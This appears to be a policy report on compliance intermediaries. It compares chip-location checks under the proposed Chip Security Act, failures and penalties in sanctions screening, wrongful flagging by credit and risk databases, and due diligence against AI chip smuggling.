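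Suppose a buyer declares that its chips are in Johor, Malaysia, and the landmark server is in nearby Singapore. A reply within 2 milliseconds places the chip no more than 200 kilometres from the server. That rules out the Chinese island of Hainan, nearly 2,000 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take almost 20 milliseconds. A reply after 30 milliseconds proves little, since the chip could be in southern China or in Johor on a congested network. Delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. To fake a location in Johor, a smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and use it on a machine there.

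A smuggler would more likely disconnect the chip. The server would then get no reply, just as it would if the chip were broken or in storage. A missing reply doesn't prove diversion, but officials can use it to decide where to send an inspector, which is especially useful to an agency with few of them.

The check also can't show who is using a chip. If a Chinese company rents computing power from the data centre in Johor, every chip stays where the buyer said it would be. Another bill, the AI Overwatch Act, deals with that kind of remote access.

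### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would give the Secretary of Commerce one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad or transferred within a foreign country. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a proposed replacement text, includes periodic on-site audits and certifications by an American company that it still controls the chips among the options, so the mechanism need not be an electronic ping. The later committee text keeps a choice of methods, according to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). The Commerce Department could therefore carry out the Act largely through the audits and declarations that the technology was supposed to improve on.

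Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out a flaw in the audit option. The text provides for "periodic" inspections, while nuclear inspectors come at random or at very short notice. If a data centre had replaced 100 of its 1,000 servers with dummies (invented figures), an inspector who opened 20 at random would have an 88 percent chance of finding at least one dummy, and opening 45 would raise the chance above 99 percent. But an operator who knew the date a month ahead could borrow real servers for the day, and then even opening all 1,000 would not reveal the substitution.

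The claim that chips can't be tracked looks weak. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade body, told Congress in March 2026 that the tracking rules were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026). Foster says they never put this in writing. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would make foreign companies that rent out its chips install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits.

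The association's complaint about cost and trust is stronger. According to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, it warned that "complex, costly, and unproven security features" could undermine confidence in American chips abroad. Someone has to run the landmark servers and follow up on every chip that stops responding. Buyers may also fear that a chip that reports its location has other hidden functions. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged tracking and shut-off features in its H20 chip.

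Building the check into the product doesn't remove the intermediary either. GeoComply, which sells location verification, signed a letter supporting the bill and could gain customers from it. Under Nvidia's own scheme, the company that profits from selling the chips also supplies the software that monitors them. A ping is harder to skew in a client's favor than an audit, but someone still decides how many missed replies to tolerate before raising an alarm. That limit could matter as much as the match threshold does in a bank.

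As of 5 December 2026 the bill is not law. Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced it with Foster in May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton sponsors the Senate companion (FDD Action, 2026). Amodei supports the bill too. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with two other chip measures. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measure will probably become law, but both houses still have to vote on the final text and the president has to sign it. Given the one-year deadline, chipmakers might not have to comply until the end of 2027.

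### Staff, skill and what a check can measure

Public inspectors also fail, sometimes even when they have evidence of a problem. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open warnings from its supervisors when it collapsed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve's own review found that the supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. In late 2001, nuclear regulators suspected cracks at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and drafted an order to shut it down by the end of the year, but they let the owner run it until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten a cavity the size of a football into the reactor's steel lid.

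The more common objection concerns hiring. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, while Britain's institute advertised research posts in 2025 at up to about £145,000. But there are few frontier developers, so few examiners would be needed. Ten resident examiners at each of the accord's six signatories, all paid $400,000, would cost $24 million a year. Split evenly, the fee would be $4 million per company, or 0.8 percent of the revenue at which the Illinois law begins to apply. Civil service pay rules are a bigger obstacle than money, and Congress freed the main bank regulators from the ordinary pay scale in 1989. No agency will match the eight- and nine-figure offers that star engineers get, so examiners would still know less than the best people they examine.

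More funding cannot remove one limit of technical checks. A server can time a reply, and a meter could count computing operations, but no instrument can yet determine whether a model will help a terrorist or deceive its developer. Lawmakers who favour what they can measure may neglect those questions, much as Power found that companies neglected risks that were hard to audit.

Public examiners at AI companies would have the independence and access that hired auditors may lack, but they would face the same shortage of agreed standards for how safe a model has to be. Bank supervisors, by contrast, can compare a bank's capital with a required minimum, and nuclear inspectors have detailed technical specifications for each reactor.

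## What sanctions screening misses and whom it wrongly flags

Companies have bought sanctions screening for decades, and governments publish detailed notices when it fails and a listed party gets paid. This record makes sanctions screening the best place to check whether compliance intermediaries help enforce a rule or mostly produce paperwork, and whether public inspectors could do better. The notices come from OFAC in the United States and from the Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), part of the Treasury, in Britain. Since June 2022, OFSI has been able to fine a company that neither knew nor suspected it was breaking the rules.

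### A search setting and three full stops

In the summer of 2014 Metelics, an American maker of electronic components, was filling an order for a Russian company, Almaz Antey Telecommunications. It lawfully shipped part of the order in June. On 16 July OFAC listed JSC Almaz-Antey, a Russian arms group that owned 51 percent of the buyer, so the 50 percent rule barred sales to the buyer as well. Before sending the rest, Metelics ran the buyer's name through its screening software again and got no alert. On 31 July it shipped $745,322 worth of parts. That winter it sent two packets of samples, after searches that also produced no alerts.

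OFAC's *Enforcement Information for November 27, 2018* (2018) attributes the missed match to the screening software used by Cobham, Metelics's parent company. Cobham had set the outside vendor's software to "fuzzy" so that it would catch partial matches, but it returned only list entries that contained every word of the search. When staff searched for "Almaz Antey Telecom", nothing came back because the listed company's name did not include "Telecom".

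A customer can't tell from the word "fuzzy" how a product will behave. Edit distance would have failed here too, because "Telecom" and the space before it add eight characters to an eleven-character name and lower the score to 58 out of 100. Software that compares names word by word and gives extra weight to rare words would have raised an alert. A person who read the two names side by side would probably have raised one too. OFAC criticised Metelics for missing a buyer "with nearly the same name as the blocked person", and because its director of trade compliance had approved the shipments.

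Cobham paid $87,507, about 12 percent of the value of the three shipments. It learned of them only because a company negotiating to buy Metelics spotted the July shipment. The law firm Paul Weiss comments in *OFAC Reaches Settlement with Cobham Holdings, Inc. for Violations* (2018) that OFAC might once have issued only a cautionary letter for such an error. It also notes that nobody had disclosed the software's name, so the vendor's other customers could not learn from the case whether their software had the same fault.

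Apple missed a match over an even smaller difference in a name. On 24 February 2015 OFAC listed SIS d.o.o., a Slovenian company that sold apps through Apple's App Store, as part of a steroid-trafficking network. Apple screened its developers against the new names the same day, but its tool did not match the listing to "SIS DOO", the name in Apple's records. ("D.o.o." is the Slovenian equivalent of "Ltd".) In a name this short, three missing full stops are enough to take 30 points off an edit-distance score.

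Apple had two other chances to catch the company, according to OFAC's *Enforcement Information for November 25, 2019* (2019). The address in Apple's records matched the one OFAC had published. The records also contained the full name of the majority owner, whom OFAC had listed on the same day. But he appeared there as an "account administrator", and Apple screened only people recorded as developers. Apple kept selling the apps and paying for them for two years, and it let SIS transfer some of them to a company formed a few days after the listing. Apple found the match after improving its tool in February 2017, but payments to the newer company continued for months.

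Apple paid $466,912, and OFAC found that the company had shown "reckless disregard for U.S. sanctions requirements". The remedy was fairly cheap. Apple reconfigured its screening tool to account for capitalization and for the company suffixes used in different countries, and it now reviews the settings every year.

### The list that nobody has to buy

On 6 February 2023, a customer whom the British government had put on its sanctions list in 2020 opened an account with a British passport at Halifax, a trading name of Bank of Scotland. Compared with the list entry, the passport had one letter changed and one added in the forename, one letter changed in the surname, and no middle name. People commonly use the altered letters interchangeably when writing Russian names in English. The missing middle name may have lowered the match score more than the spelling changes did, if the software compared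 whole names. If the government had listed Orveyev, the invented businessman, as "Dzhamal Ivanovich Orveyev", an account for "Dzhamal Orveyev" would score only 60, even though every remaining letter matches.

The sanctions software raised no alert, but the separate check for politically exposed persons raised one the next day. Lloyds Banking Group, which runs compliance for Bank of Scotland, had bought a commercial list for that check, and the passport spelling matched an entry on it. The group had not bought a commercial list for sanctions screening, so the sanctions software lacked that spelling.

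A reviewer picked up the alert on 20 February, looked for news about the customer and discovered the sanctions. The reviewer concluded that both Britain and the EU had since removed the customer from their lists, when only the EU had. The group had not explicitly told reviewers to pass every possible sanctions link to the sanctions team. The account stayed open until 24 February, when staff investigating a related account noticed it. By then the bank had processed 24 payments worth £77,383.39, of which £75,000 had arrived after the review began.

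OFSI decided in November 2025 to fine Bank of Scotland £160,000, and published the decision in January 2026 as *Imposition of Monetary Penalty*. It would have charged twice that if the bank's group had not come forward itself. One of the eight aggravating factors OFSI named, the bank's lack of a commercial list, matters well beyond this bank. OFSI counted it against the bank while acknowledging that there is "no explicit regulatory requirement in relation to commercial lists".

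Its reason was that firms with greater exposure to sanctions can reasonably be expected to enrich the lists they search, "either by using a commercial package or undertaking their own enhancement". It also treated the missing list as aggravating in combination with the bank's failure to use a spelling it already had. On a strict reading, then, no bank has to buy anything, because it can collect alternative spellings itself.

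A bank will find that alternative hard to defend. If it compiles its own spellings and still misses someone, it must show that it did enough without an agreed standard to point to, whereas a bank that bought a well-known list can produce the contract. OFSI did not define "greater sanctions exposure" or reveal how much this factor added to the fine, so a cautious compliance officer will assume that the expectation applies and that ignoring it is expensive. A month later, OFSI's blog post *Sanctions compliance in practice* (2026) advised firms to consider commercial list providers "where your risk justifies it".

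In this way, a purchased product can become part of the expected standard without any new rule. After a failure, the regulator compares what the bank did with what it could have bought, and other banks read the notice. OFAC had already moved in this direction in the Cobham case, where it credited the company for buying new screening software and a tool that identifies companies owned by listed parties.

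Edelman's account of employment law, in which companies' own procedures came to define what the law required, only partly fits this case. Grievance procedures gave employers a defence whether or not the procedures worked. Here the product raised the standard, and there was some evidence that it worked, since a list of the same kind had identified this customer within a day.

### When the bought data is wrong

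Two more British fines show that owning the product is no defence. Okko, a Russian streaming service with an app in Apple's store, belonged to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. Britain sanctioned Sberbank in April 2022. In May Sberbank sold Okko to JSC New Opportunities, and on 29 June Britain sanctioned that company too. Apple's Irish subsidiary had by then told the London branch of Deutsche Bank to pay Okko, and it gave a second instruction the next day. The two payments, totalling £635,618.75, went out on 30 June and 28 July.

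Apple's subsidiary and the bank both bought ownership data from outside vendors, but neither dataset listed the new owner. Several press articles had reported the sale in May. The vendors may have had trouble with their usual sources, because Russia began withholding company register information in mid-2022.

Conventus Law's *OFSI's latest enforcement actions emphasise the importance of effective due diligence* points out that OFSI penalised both ends of the same payments, not only the company that ordered them. In its *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026) for Apple's subsidiary, OFSI described using screening vendors as "good compliance practice" but still fined the subsidiary £390,000. OFSI thought the subsidiary could have found Okko's owner by asking Okko. App developers had to certify their own sanctions status, but nobody asked the Russian developers who owned them.

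Deutsche Bank paid a £165,000 penalty. OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026) treats the bank's reliance on its vendor as neither mitigating nor aggravating, and counts its later decision to take on additional list vendors as mitigating. So lacking a commercial list can raise a fine and buying another can lower it, but a bank that relied on a faulty list still has to pay.

This partly answers the critics who expect bought compliance to become a shield. It also benefits vendors, because fines create demand for their products, and when a product fails, the customer pays and the regulator doesn't name the vendor. Supporters of private checkers count on their having a reputation to lose. Cobham's vendor lost at least some of Cobham's business, since the company replaced its software, but a fault that stays anonymous can't lose a vendor its other customers. In the Okko case, the customer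 corrected its vendors. After someone raised an unrelated concern, Apple's subsidiary commissioned a separate report on Okko, learned who probably owned it, and told its vendors.

### A warning that nobody acted on

The largest of these fines has the least to do with software. Sabre Global Technologies, the British arm of a travel-booking company, gave Ural Airlines access to a system that travel agents use to book flights. Britain listed the airline on 19 May 2022. Sabre's third-party screening tool did not flag the listing to its compliance team, but the company's lawyers told it about the listing the same day. The manager responsible misunderstood which Sabre company held the contract and, while leaving the job, did not pass the information on. For a time the company had no permanent head of legal or compliance.

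Sabre's bank did better. When Ural Airlines sent a payment on 3 June, the bank held it and had told Sabre why by 6 June. It held another in July. Sabre responded by looking for a way to receive the money through its American bank, and in September the airline sent a test payment of $200. Sabre left the airline connected until 6 December.

OFSI fined Sabre £1,000,920.59 (*Imposition of Monetary Penalty*, 2026). A&O Shearman's *Travel technology company fined GBP1 million for breaches of UK financial sanctions* (2026) identifies this as OFSI's first circumvention case, and the circumvention mattered much more than the software. The bank could refuse the money and would have been fined for taking it, so it behaved as the theory of gatekeeper liability predicts. But it had no say over the booking system.

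A comparison of the cases gives a rough idea of how much a better product would have changed.

| Company | Penalty | Clue already available | Would a different product have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobham | $87,507 | Two rare words in both names | Yes |
| Apple | $466,912 | Same address; owner's name on file | Not needed, as new settings fixed the old one |
| Bank of Scotland | £160,000 | Spelling on a list the group held | Probably, though so would using that list |
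| Apple's Irish subsidiary | £390,000 | Press reports of the sale | Only one with fresher data |
| Deutsche Bank | £165,000 | Press reports of the sale | Only one with fresher data |
| Sabre | £1,000,920.59 | Messages from its lawyers and bank | Probably not |

In every case, somebody could have identified the listed party from information that was public or already inside the company. That suggests regulators would achieve more if companies tested and connected what they already have than if they bought more, though OFSI's notices encourage both.

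### Failures that somebody found

Penalty notices are a poor guide to how often screening fails. All six companies reported themselves, usually after discovering the breach by accident, such as through a company sale or an inquiry into a different account. If no one detects a listed person, there is no penalty notice. Companies that find their own breaches also tend to be larger and have a compliance department, so the worst performers may be missing from the record. The British sample is also very small. According to Steptoe's *OFSI makes first use of new settlement mechanism* (2026), the fine on Apple's subsidiary was only the fifteenth OFSI had imposed, nine years after Parliament gave it the power.

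Screening's successes are just as hard to count. British firms reported £37 billion of frozen assets in 2024–25, up from £24.4 billion a year earlier, so the system as a whole catches a lot. But much of that money could belong to people so well known that banks would have frozen it without screening software.

### The regulator's own test

A regulator can avoid both problems by testing the tools itself. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises British financial firms, built a tool in-house that checks whether a firm's software recognises listed people and companies. *New data driven approach utilising supervisory technology*, published by the banks' trade association UK Finance, describes the design. The FCA supplies a synthetic data set, and each firm loads it into its own screening system. This is similar to an auditor entering altered names, except that the firm neither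 chooses nor pays the tester.

The FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls* (2023), which covers more than 90 firms, reports that some systems raised no alert for certain names on the official British list, and that some firms could not justify the omission. Several firms did not know how their software was calibrated or when the vendor updated the lists, so they could not tell whether they were searching the right ones.

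The FCA had assessed more than 150 firms, some of them with the tool, by the time it published *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* in May 2026. When names in the test data exactly matched those on the sanctions list, 90 percent of the alerts identified the right party, compared with 75 percent when the names were slightly altered. Both figures rose as the testing went on.

These percentages measure how many of the alerts that firms raised pointed to the right person, so they leave out names that raised no alert. If a firm received 100 misspelled names and its software raised 40 alerts, 30 of them for the right person, it would score 75 percent despite missing 70 names. The FCA judges firms to be generally effective on exact names, but its findings don't include the share of test names that raised no alert, which would be the most useful figure.

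The FCA found that some systems left a title such as "Sheikh" attached to a name, and the extra letters pulled the score below the threshold. Others skipped one-word names, or names containing digits, by default. Some names exceeded the software's character limit and failed without an alert. In several cases the firm had to ask its vendor why a name had not come up. The FCA also found errors and omissions in vendors' lists, and some firms still relied on old vendor settings that nobody had reassessed.

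None of these is a hard problem in name matching. Anyone who ran the official list through the software and checked which names it missed would have found them. Some firms did little testing of this kind, and others accepted their vendor's assurances. The critics are right about those firms, which had bought a screening product and had records to show for it, but did not know what it did.

The market gives firms little reason to find out what their screening misses. In 2024–25, 81 percent of the firms that file financial crime returns with the FCA screened their customers repeatedly. Of these, 95 percent had found no true match among their clients since 2022. Most of them probably have no listed clients. But software that recognised nobody would also have found no true matches, so these firms can't learn from experience whether their product works. A vendor can still please them by flagging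 fewer customers, because that cuts false alarms.

Firms can also flag the right name and then mishandle the alert, which the FCA reports was a common cause of breaches. Over a quarter of firms took three to five days on average to close a name alert, and money can leave an account in that time. At one wholesale bank, analysts under pressure to meet internal targets skipped the required escalation and missed a link to the sanctioned owner of some ships, and a stricter threshold would have given them more alerts to review.

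As supporters of public inspection would hope, the public test found faults that the firms, their vendors and presumably their auditors had left in place, without waiting for a breach. It was also easy to repeat across many firms. It worked because the testers knew in advance whether each name was on the list.

### Alerts on the wrong person

In 2011 Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California, to buy a car on credit. The staff turned him down, saying he was on the government's "terrorist list". He was not on it, but his name was similar to one on OFAC's list, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled* (2021).

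The alert came from TransUnion, a big American credit-reporting company, which sold it as an addition to its ordinary credit reports. According to the US Supreme Court's *Transunion LLC v. Ramirez*, third-party software compared only a consumer's first and last name with those on the list, and if both matched, TransUnion marked the report as a "potential match". Credit files normally include a date of birth, and OFAC publishes birth dates for many of the people it lists, so TransUnion could have ruled out many of these false matches by comparing the dates.

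Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people whose files carried such an alert. The jury awarded each of them nearly $1,000 under the credit-reporting statute and more than $6,000 in punitive damages, over $60 million in total, according to the Federalist Society's summary. An appeal court cut this to about $40 million. In 2021 the Supreme Court overturned the award, holding that only the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to a business had suffered the concrete harm needed to sue in federal court. The Court likened the false alerts in the other 6,332 files to a defamatory letter that its writer leaves in a desk drawer.

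TransUnion is one of the few compliance intermediaries that have had to defend their own product in court. It could be sued because an American statute protects the accuracy of credit reports. No comparable law made Cobham's software vendor liable for a missed match. The ruling narrowed the statute's protection, so a company that wrongly flags thousands of people can now be sued for damages in federal court only by those whose alerts it passed on to others.

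### A damaging entry about the right person

Better matching would have spared Ramirez but not Finsbury Park Mosque in north London. The software identified the mosque correctly, but the entry about it was false.

The mosque appeared in World-Check, a database then owned by Thomson Reuters that banks use to judge how risky a customer is. World-Check holds far more than government lists. Inforrm (2017), a media-law blog, gives a reported estimate of 2.7 million people and organisations, including alleged money launderers, terrorists and fraudsters. Britain has sanctioned just over 3,300 people, businesses and ships under its Russia regime, according to the UK government's *UK issues largest penalty for financial sanctions breaches*.

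World-Check's profile alleged that there were grounds to suspect the mosque still had connections to terrorism. The mosque had once been notorious, but since 2005 its managers had run it entirely within the law. HSBC closed the mosque's account in 2014 because of the profile, according to Middle East Eye's *UK mosque wins apology over 'terrorism' database listing*. The Baron's *Thomson Reuters agrees to pay damages to mosque over false 'terrorism' allegation* (2017) reports that several other banks then refused to accept it as a customer. In February 2017 Thomson Reuters apologised in court and agreed to pay £10,000 and the mosque's legal costs.

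A single vendor's mistake can follow a customer from bank to bank, because the next bank may well subscribe to the same database. People on the British government's sanctions list can ask a minister to reconsider and then go to court, but people in a private database must first discover the entry, which only subscribers can see, and then sue for defamation or press the vendor to remove it.

OFSI's advice after the Bank of Scotland case needs some care. The office wants banks to have more spellings of the names that governments have listed, and a commercial sanctions list can provide them without accusing anybody new. A risk database, however, adds new people on the vendor's own evidence. A bank that buys both from the same company could easily start treating entries in both the same way.

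### Why a bank lets a lawful customer go

It is hard to say how many lawful customers have lost accounts this way. Middle East Eye reports that HSBC and other banks closed the accounts of several other Muslim individuals and charities around the same time as the mosque's. The mosque's solicitors told IBTimes UK's *Businessmen, royal families, charities sue over Thomson Reuters terror database list* (2017) that 25 to 30 others had contacted them, believing that they were also in the database. These reports are consistent with each other, but they are weak evidence of scale because the people who contacted the solicitors had no proof that they were listed, and a bank may close an account for reasons unrelated to a vendor.

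Banks can have a financial incentive to drop customers who are almost certainly not on a sanctions list. Suppose, for illustration, that a customer's name resembles a listed one, his account earns the bank £40 a year, and an analyst judges that there is a 1 in 2,000 chance he is the listed person. If wrongly keeping him cost the bank as much as Bank of Scotland's £160,000 fine, the expected loss would be £80, twice what the account earns in a year, so the bank would do better to close it.

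That overstates the danger from OFSI, which has fined few companies and would not fine for every error. But an hour of an analyst's time could cost more than £40, and the alert may return whenever the list or the customer's details change. The bank could drop him as a customer without being prejudiced or even especially nervous.

Firms are not fined under sanctions law for wrongly flagging a customer, and the official findings pay little attention to the people affected. In 2023 the FCA said that over-sensitive software strained busy staff and led to errors in reviewing alerts. Its 2026 findings describe it as good practice for firms to use intelligence to add customers linked to sanctions evasion to internal watchlists. This is sensible against smugglers who keep changing company names, but a customer listed by mistake will usually have no way of knowing the list exists.

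## Whether due diligence keeps AI chips from barred buyers

The American export controls on AI chips are the AI rules that most resemble sanctions. The government restricts who may have a product, and the companies that sell it must find out who the buyer really is. This is harder than a bank's sanctions screening, because a chip seller must judge both who the customer is and where a server will be a year after the sale. The main danger is diversion, in which the declared buyer passes a controlled product to a barred one.

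Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to China. It later extended the requirement to other countries and to foreign companies with a Chinese parent company. BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names companies that need a licence to buy American goods and usually won't get one.

### What a seller has to find out

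A seller starts, as a bank does, by searching for the buyer's name on the Entity List, the Treasury's sanctions list and a few others. The seller also needs to know who will use the chips, where, and for what, which no list shows.

American export law bars a company from going ahead with a sale if it has "knowledge" that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. Knowledge includes being aware of a high probability, and BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) warns sellers not to "self-blind". Even so, a chip seller has a weaker incentive to investigate its buyers than a bank under strict liability. If it ships chips to China without a licence, it is in breach whatever it believed. But if it sells lawfully to a company in Malaysia that sends the chips on to China, its liability depends largely on what it knew or had reason to know,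 so it may gain little from asking a question whose answer would stop the sale.

The guidance, dated 13 May 2025, lists eleven red flags and seven checks. Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia, incorporated in March 2024, orders 4,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. It is not on any list of barred buyers, but it bought no such chips before the controls began in October 2022, which is a red flag. Under the guidance, the seller should look up when the company was incorporated, who owns it and whether its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. The seller should also ask for a signed certificate that names everyone in the deal, the end user and the end use. Because the buyer rents out computing power, it should affirm that its own customers are not headquartered in China.

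The data centre should confirm in writing that it has the electricity, cooling and space to run the servers. Four thousand H100s fill 500 servers, each drawing up to about 10 kilowatts, so the building needs up to about 5 megawatts, excluding cooling. BIS recommends extra scrutiny for data centres of 10 megawatts or more, which could run roughly twice this order. BIS also calls it a best practice for the seller to visit the site or use "independent third-party certified auditors", but does not specify who should certify the auditors or what they should count.

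Much of this information comes from the buyer, and a dishonest buyer will sign any statement the seller requests. The signature still has some use, because prosecutors can use a false statement against the buyer, and BIS treats a refusal to sign as a possible red flag. Better checks rely on other parties' records, such as a company register or an electricity contract.

Honest buyers also trigger the red flags. Demand for AI chips rose sharply soon after October 2022, so many legitimate cloud companies are new and had never bought such chips before. BIS lets sellers decide how many red flags should stop a sale, as the Treasury lets banks set the match threshold. It also tells companies that already collect certificates that they need not replace their own practice with its suggested questions.

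### The stricter rule for chip factories

BIS went further with foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, after a failure at the largest, Taiwan's TSMC. The United States has effectively barred TSMC from making advanced chips for the Chinese company Huawei since 2020. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's AI processors and found a chip that TSMC had made. The order had reportedly come through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, and in January 2025 the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List.

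SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimates that Huawei relied on a large stockpile of TSMC-made chips to produce its AI processors through 2024 and 2025, and that output would otherwise have been much lower.

Sophgo was not on any list of barred buyers when it ordered chips from TSMC, so a name search would have cleared it. But a foundry knows far more about a customer's product than a server dealer does, because it makes the chip from the customer's design. TSMC could at least see that a company from the bitcoin business wanted a large processor of the kind used for AI. There is no public record of whether its staff asked why.

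The foundry rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, presumes that any logic chip made with a process of 16 nanometres or below is a restricted AI chip for data centres, so selling it requires the corresponding licence. The presumption is overcome if BIS has approved or authorised the designer, if the foundry itself packages the chip outside China and confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors, or if a packaging company on a BIS list confirms the transistor count.

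Anyone with the design can estimate a chip's transistor count by multiplying its area by the transistor density of the manufacturing process. At 90 million transistors per square millimetre, a phone-sized chip of 100 square millimetres has about 9 billion and passes easily, while an AI processor of 600 square millimetres has about 54 billion and fails.

This rule differs from the guidance for sellers in two useful ways. A foundry that learns nothing about its customer must refuse the order or get a licence, whereas a server dealer that learns nothing may still be able to sell. The rule's test also concerns a physical property of the chip rather than the buyer's intentions. In addition, the rule makes packaging companies into compliance intermediaries that BIS selects and the industry pays.

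The rule on foundry checks does little if nobody enforces it. Tom's Hardware reported in mid-2026 that Chris McGuire, a chip-controls analyst, could not tell from the Commerce Department's latest announcement whether the department was enforcing the checks.

### Estimating what got through

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which has the most detailed public estimate, estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a central figure of 660,000. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one. The central figure would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

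Epoch AI, a research group, estimated chip smuggling from both ends of the trade. At the export end, it added up the chips that indictments and journalists have described as diverted or missing, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced the total to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then scaled it up to allow for undiscovered smuggling.

The second adjustment, for undetected smuggling, matters most. Epoch assumes that investigators have found between 10 and 80 percent of the diverted chips, with a middle value of 25 percent. If 150,000 of the alleged chips really reached China, for example, the total would be 600,000 at the middle value, 1.5 million if investigators found 10 percent, and under 190,000 if they found 80 percent. Epoch based its range partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, and chip smuggling may be easier or harder to detect than either.

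Epoch made its estimate from the Chinese end by multiplying the number of dealers in smuggled chips by each dealer's yearly sales, then adding an allowance for chips that bypass dealers. For 2024 it assumed roughly 38 to 150 dealers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips. Its central estimate was about 700,000 chips, compared with 530,000 from the export end. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because some of the same chips appear in both calculations and the highest assumed sales per dealer are almost 60 times the lowest.

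The dealer method comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, so its earlier estimate isn't fully independent either. CNAS estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. CNAS (2025) also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

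According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Some of the gap may have an innocent explanation, because China records imports by country of origin and so may count Malaysian servers that arrive through dealers in other countries. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records, trade data and company records to trace three likely routes for restricted Nvidia chips, including direct acquisition by universities and research institutes.

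These sources leave little doubt that many chips reached barred buyers. They do not give a failure rate for due diligence, because nobody knows how many orders sellers turned down. Epoch's list of cases leaves out attempts known to have failed.

### The Super Micro charges

Two buyers account for almost nine-tenths of the 282,000 alleged chips. The larger case concerns servers made by Super Micro Computer, an American company. In March 2026 federal prosecutors unsealed charges against Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and director, and two other men. According to CFO Dive, the prosecutors allege that the men worked with brokers and customers in China to place orders through a company in Southeast Asia, which then sent servers on to China. The servers at issue were worth about $2.5 billion.

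That figure is not the value of the servers prosecutors have specifically traced to China. Epoch points out that the indictment explicitly places $510 million of servers there, all from April and May 2025, but also alleges that most of the servers ordered at the defendants' direction ended up in China.

No court has tested these allegations. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*). The indictment does not name Super Micro. In August the company announced that an inquiry led by its independent directors had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme. The company had also disciplined or dismissed staff in sales, technical support and business development for breaking its policies.

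Compliance checks on these orders reportedly took place but failed because of deception. The amount of electricity the chips needed would have been hard to disguise from anyone who calculated it. Epoch puts the order at around 80,000 chips, which means some 10,000 servers and more than 100 megawatts. The indictment alleges that the buyer could neither store nor use so much equipment. Someone without technical skill could compare the orders with the buyer's electricity supply, but they would need to work outside the sales department and have the authority to hold a shipment. The accused include a co-founder, which suggests why no one may have made that comparison.

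In 2024 the accounting firm EY resigned as Super Micro's auditor partway through its work, saying it could no longer rely on what management told it. A board member then led an investigation that reviewed eleven export transactions and found no sign that anyone was trying to get around export controls. Court records suggest that the alleged scheme was running at the time. If, hypothetically, 5 percent of the company's export transactions had been part of the scheme, a random sample of eleven would have had a 43 percent chance of including at least one, and the investigator would still have had to notice something wrong with the paperwork.

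### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023. By November 2025 it had imported Nvidia hardware containing at least 136,000 chips, according to press reports that Epoch quotes. Nvidia's staff had catalogued equipment equal to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch treats the remaining 50,000 as possibly diverted, but its model allows that none were, since they could be in storage, in transit or at a site nobody visited.

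According to a timeline that the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) published on 16 November, Commerce began investigating in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month American agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive.

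BIS did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until 23 November 2026, seventeen months later. In the listing rule, BIS cites a "significant risk" of involvement in diversion but does not say that any took place, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes. The company says it complies with American export law. Singapore investigated the former chief executive and found no basis for prosecution, but is still examining whether the company broke Singaporean law, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

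For those seventeen months, a supplier other than Nvidia that searched the Entity List for Megaspeed would have found nothing. Other sellers can search the government's list but not Nvidia's. So Nvidia acted much faster than the government, but only after officials had asked for its files, and its decision applied only to its own sales.

CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that Megaspeed has since hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips and verify its compliance. The census could settle the matter if the firm matches serial numbers with import records and publishes the result, but Megaspeed, as the client, decides whether it does.

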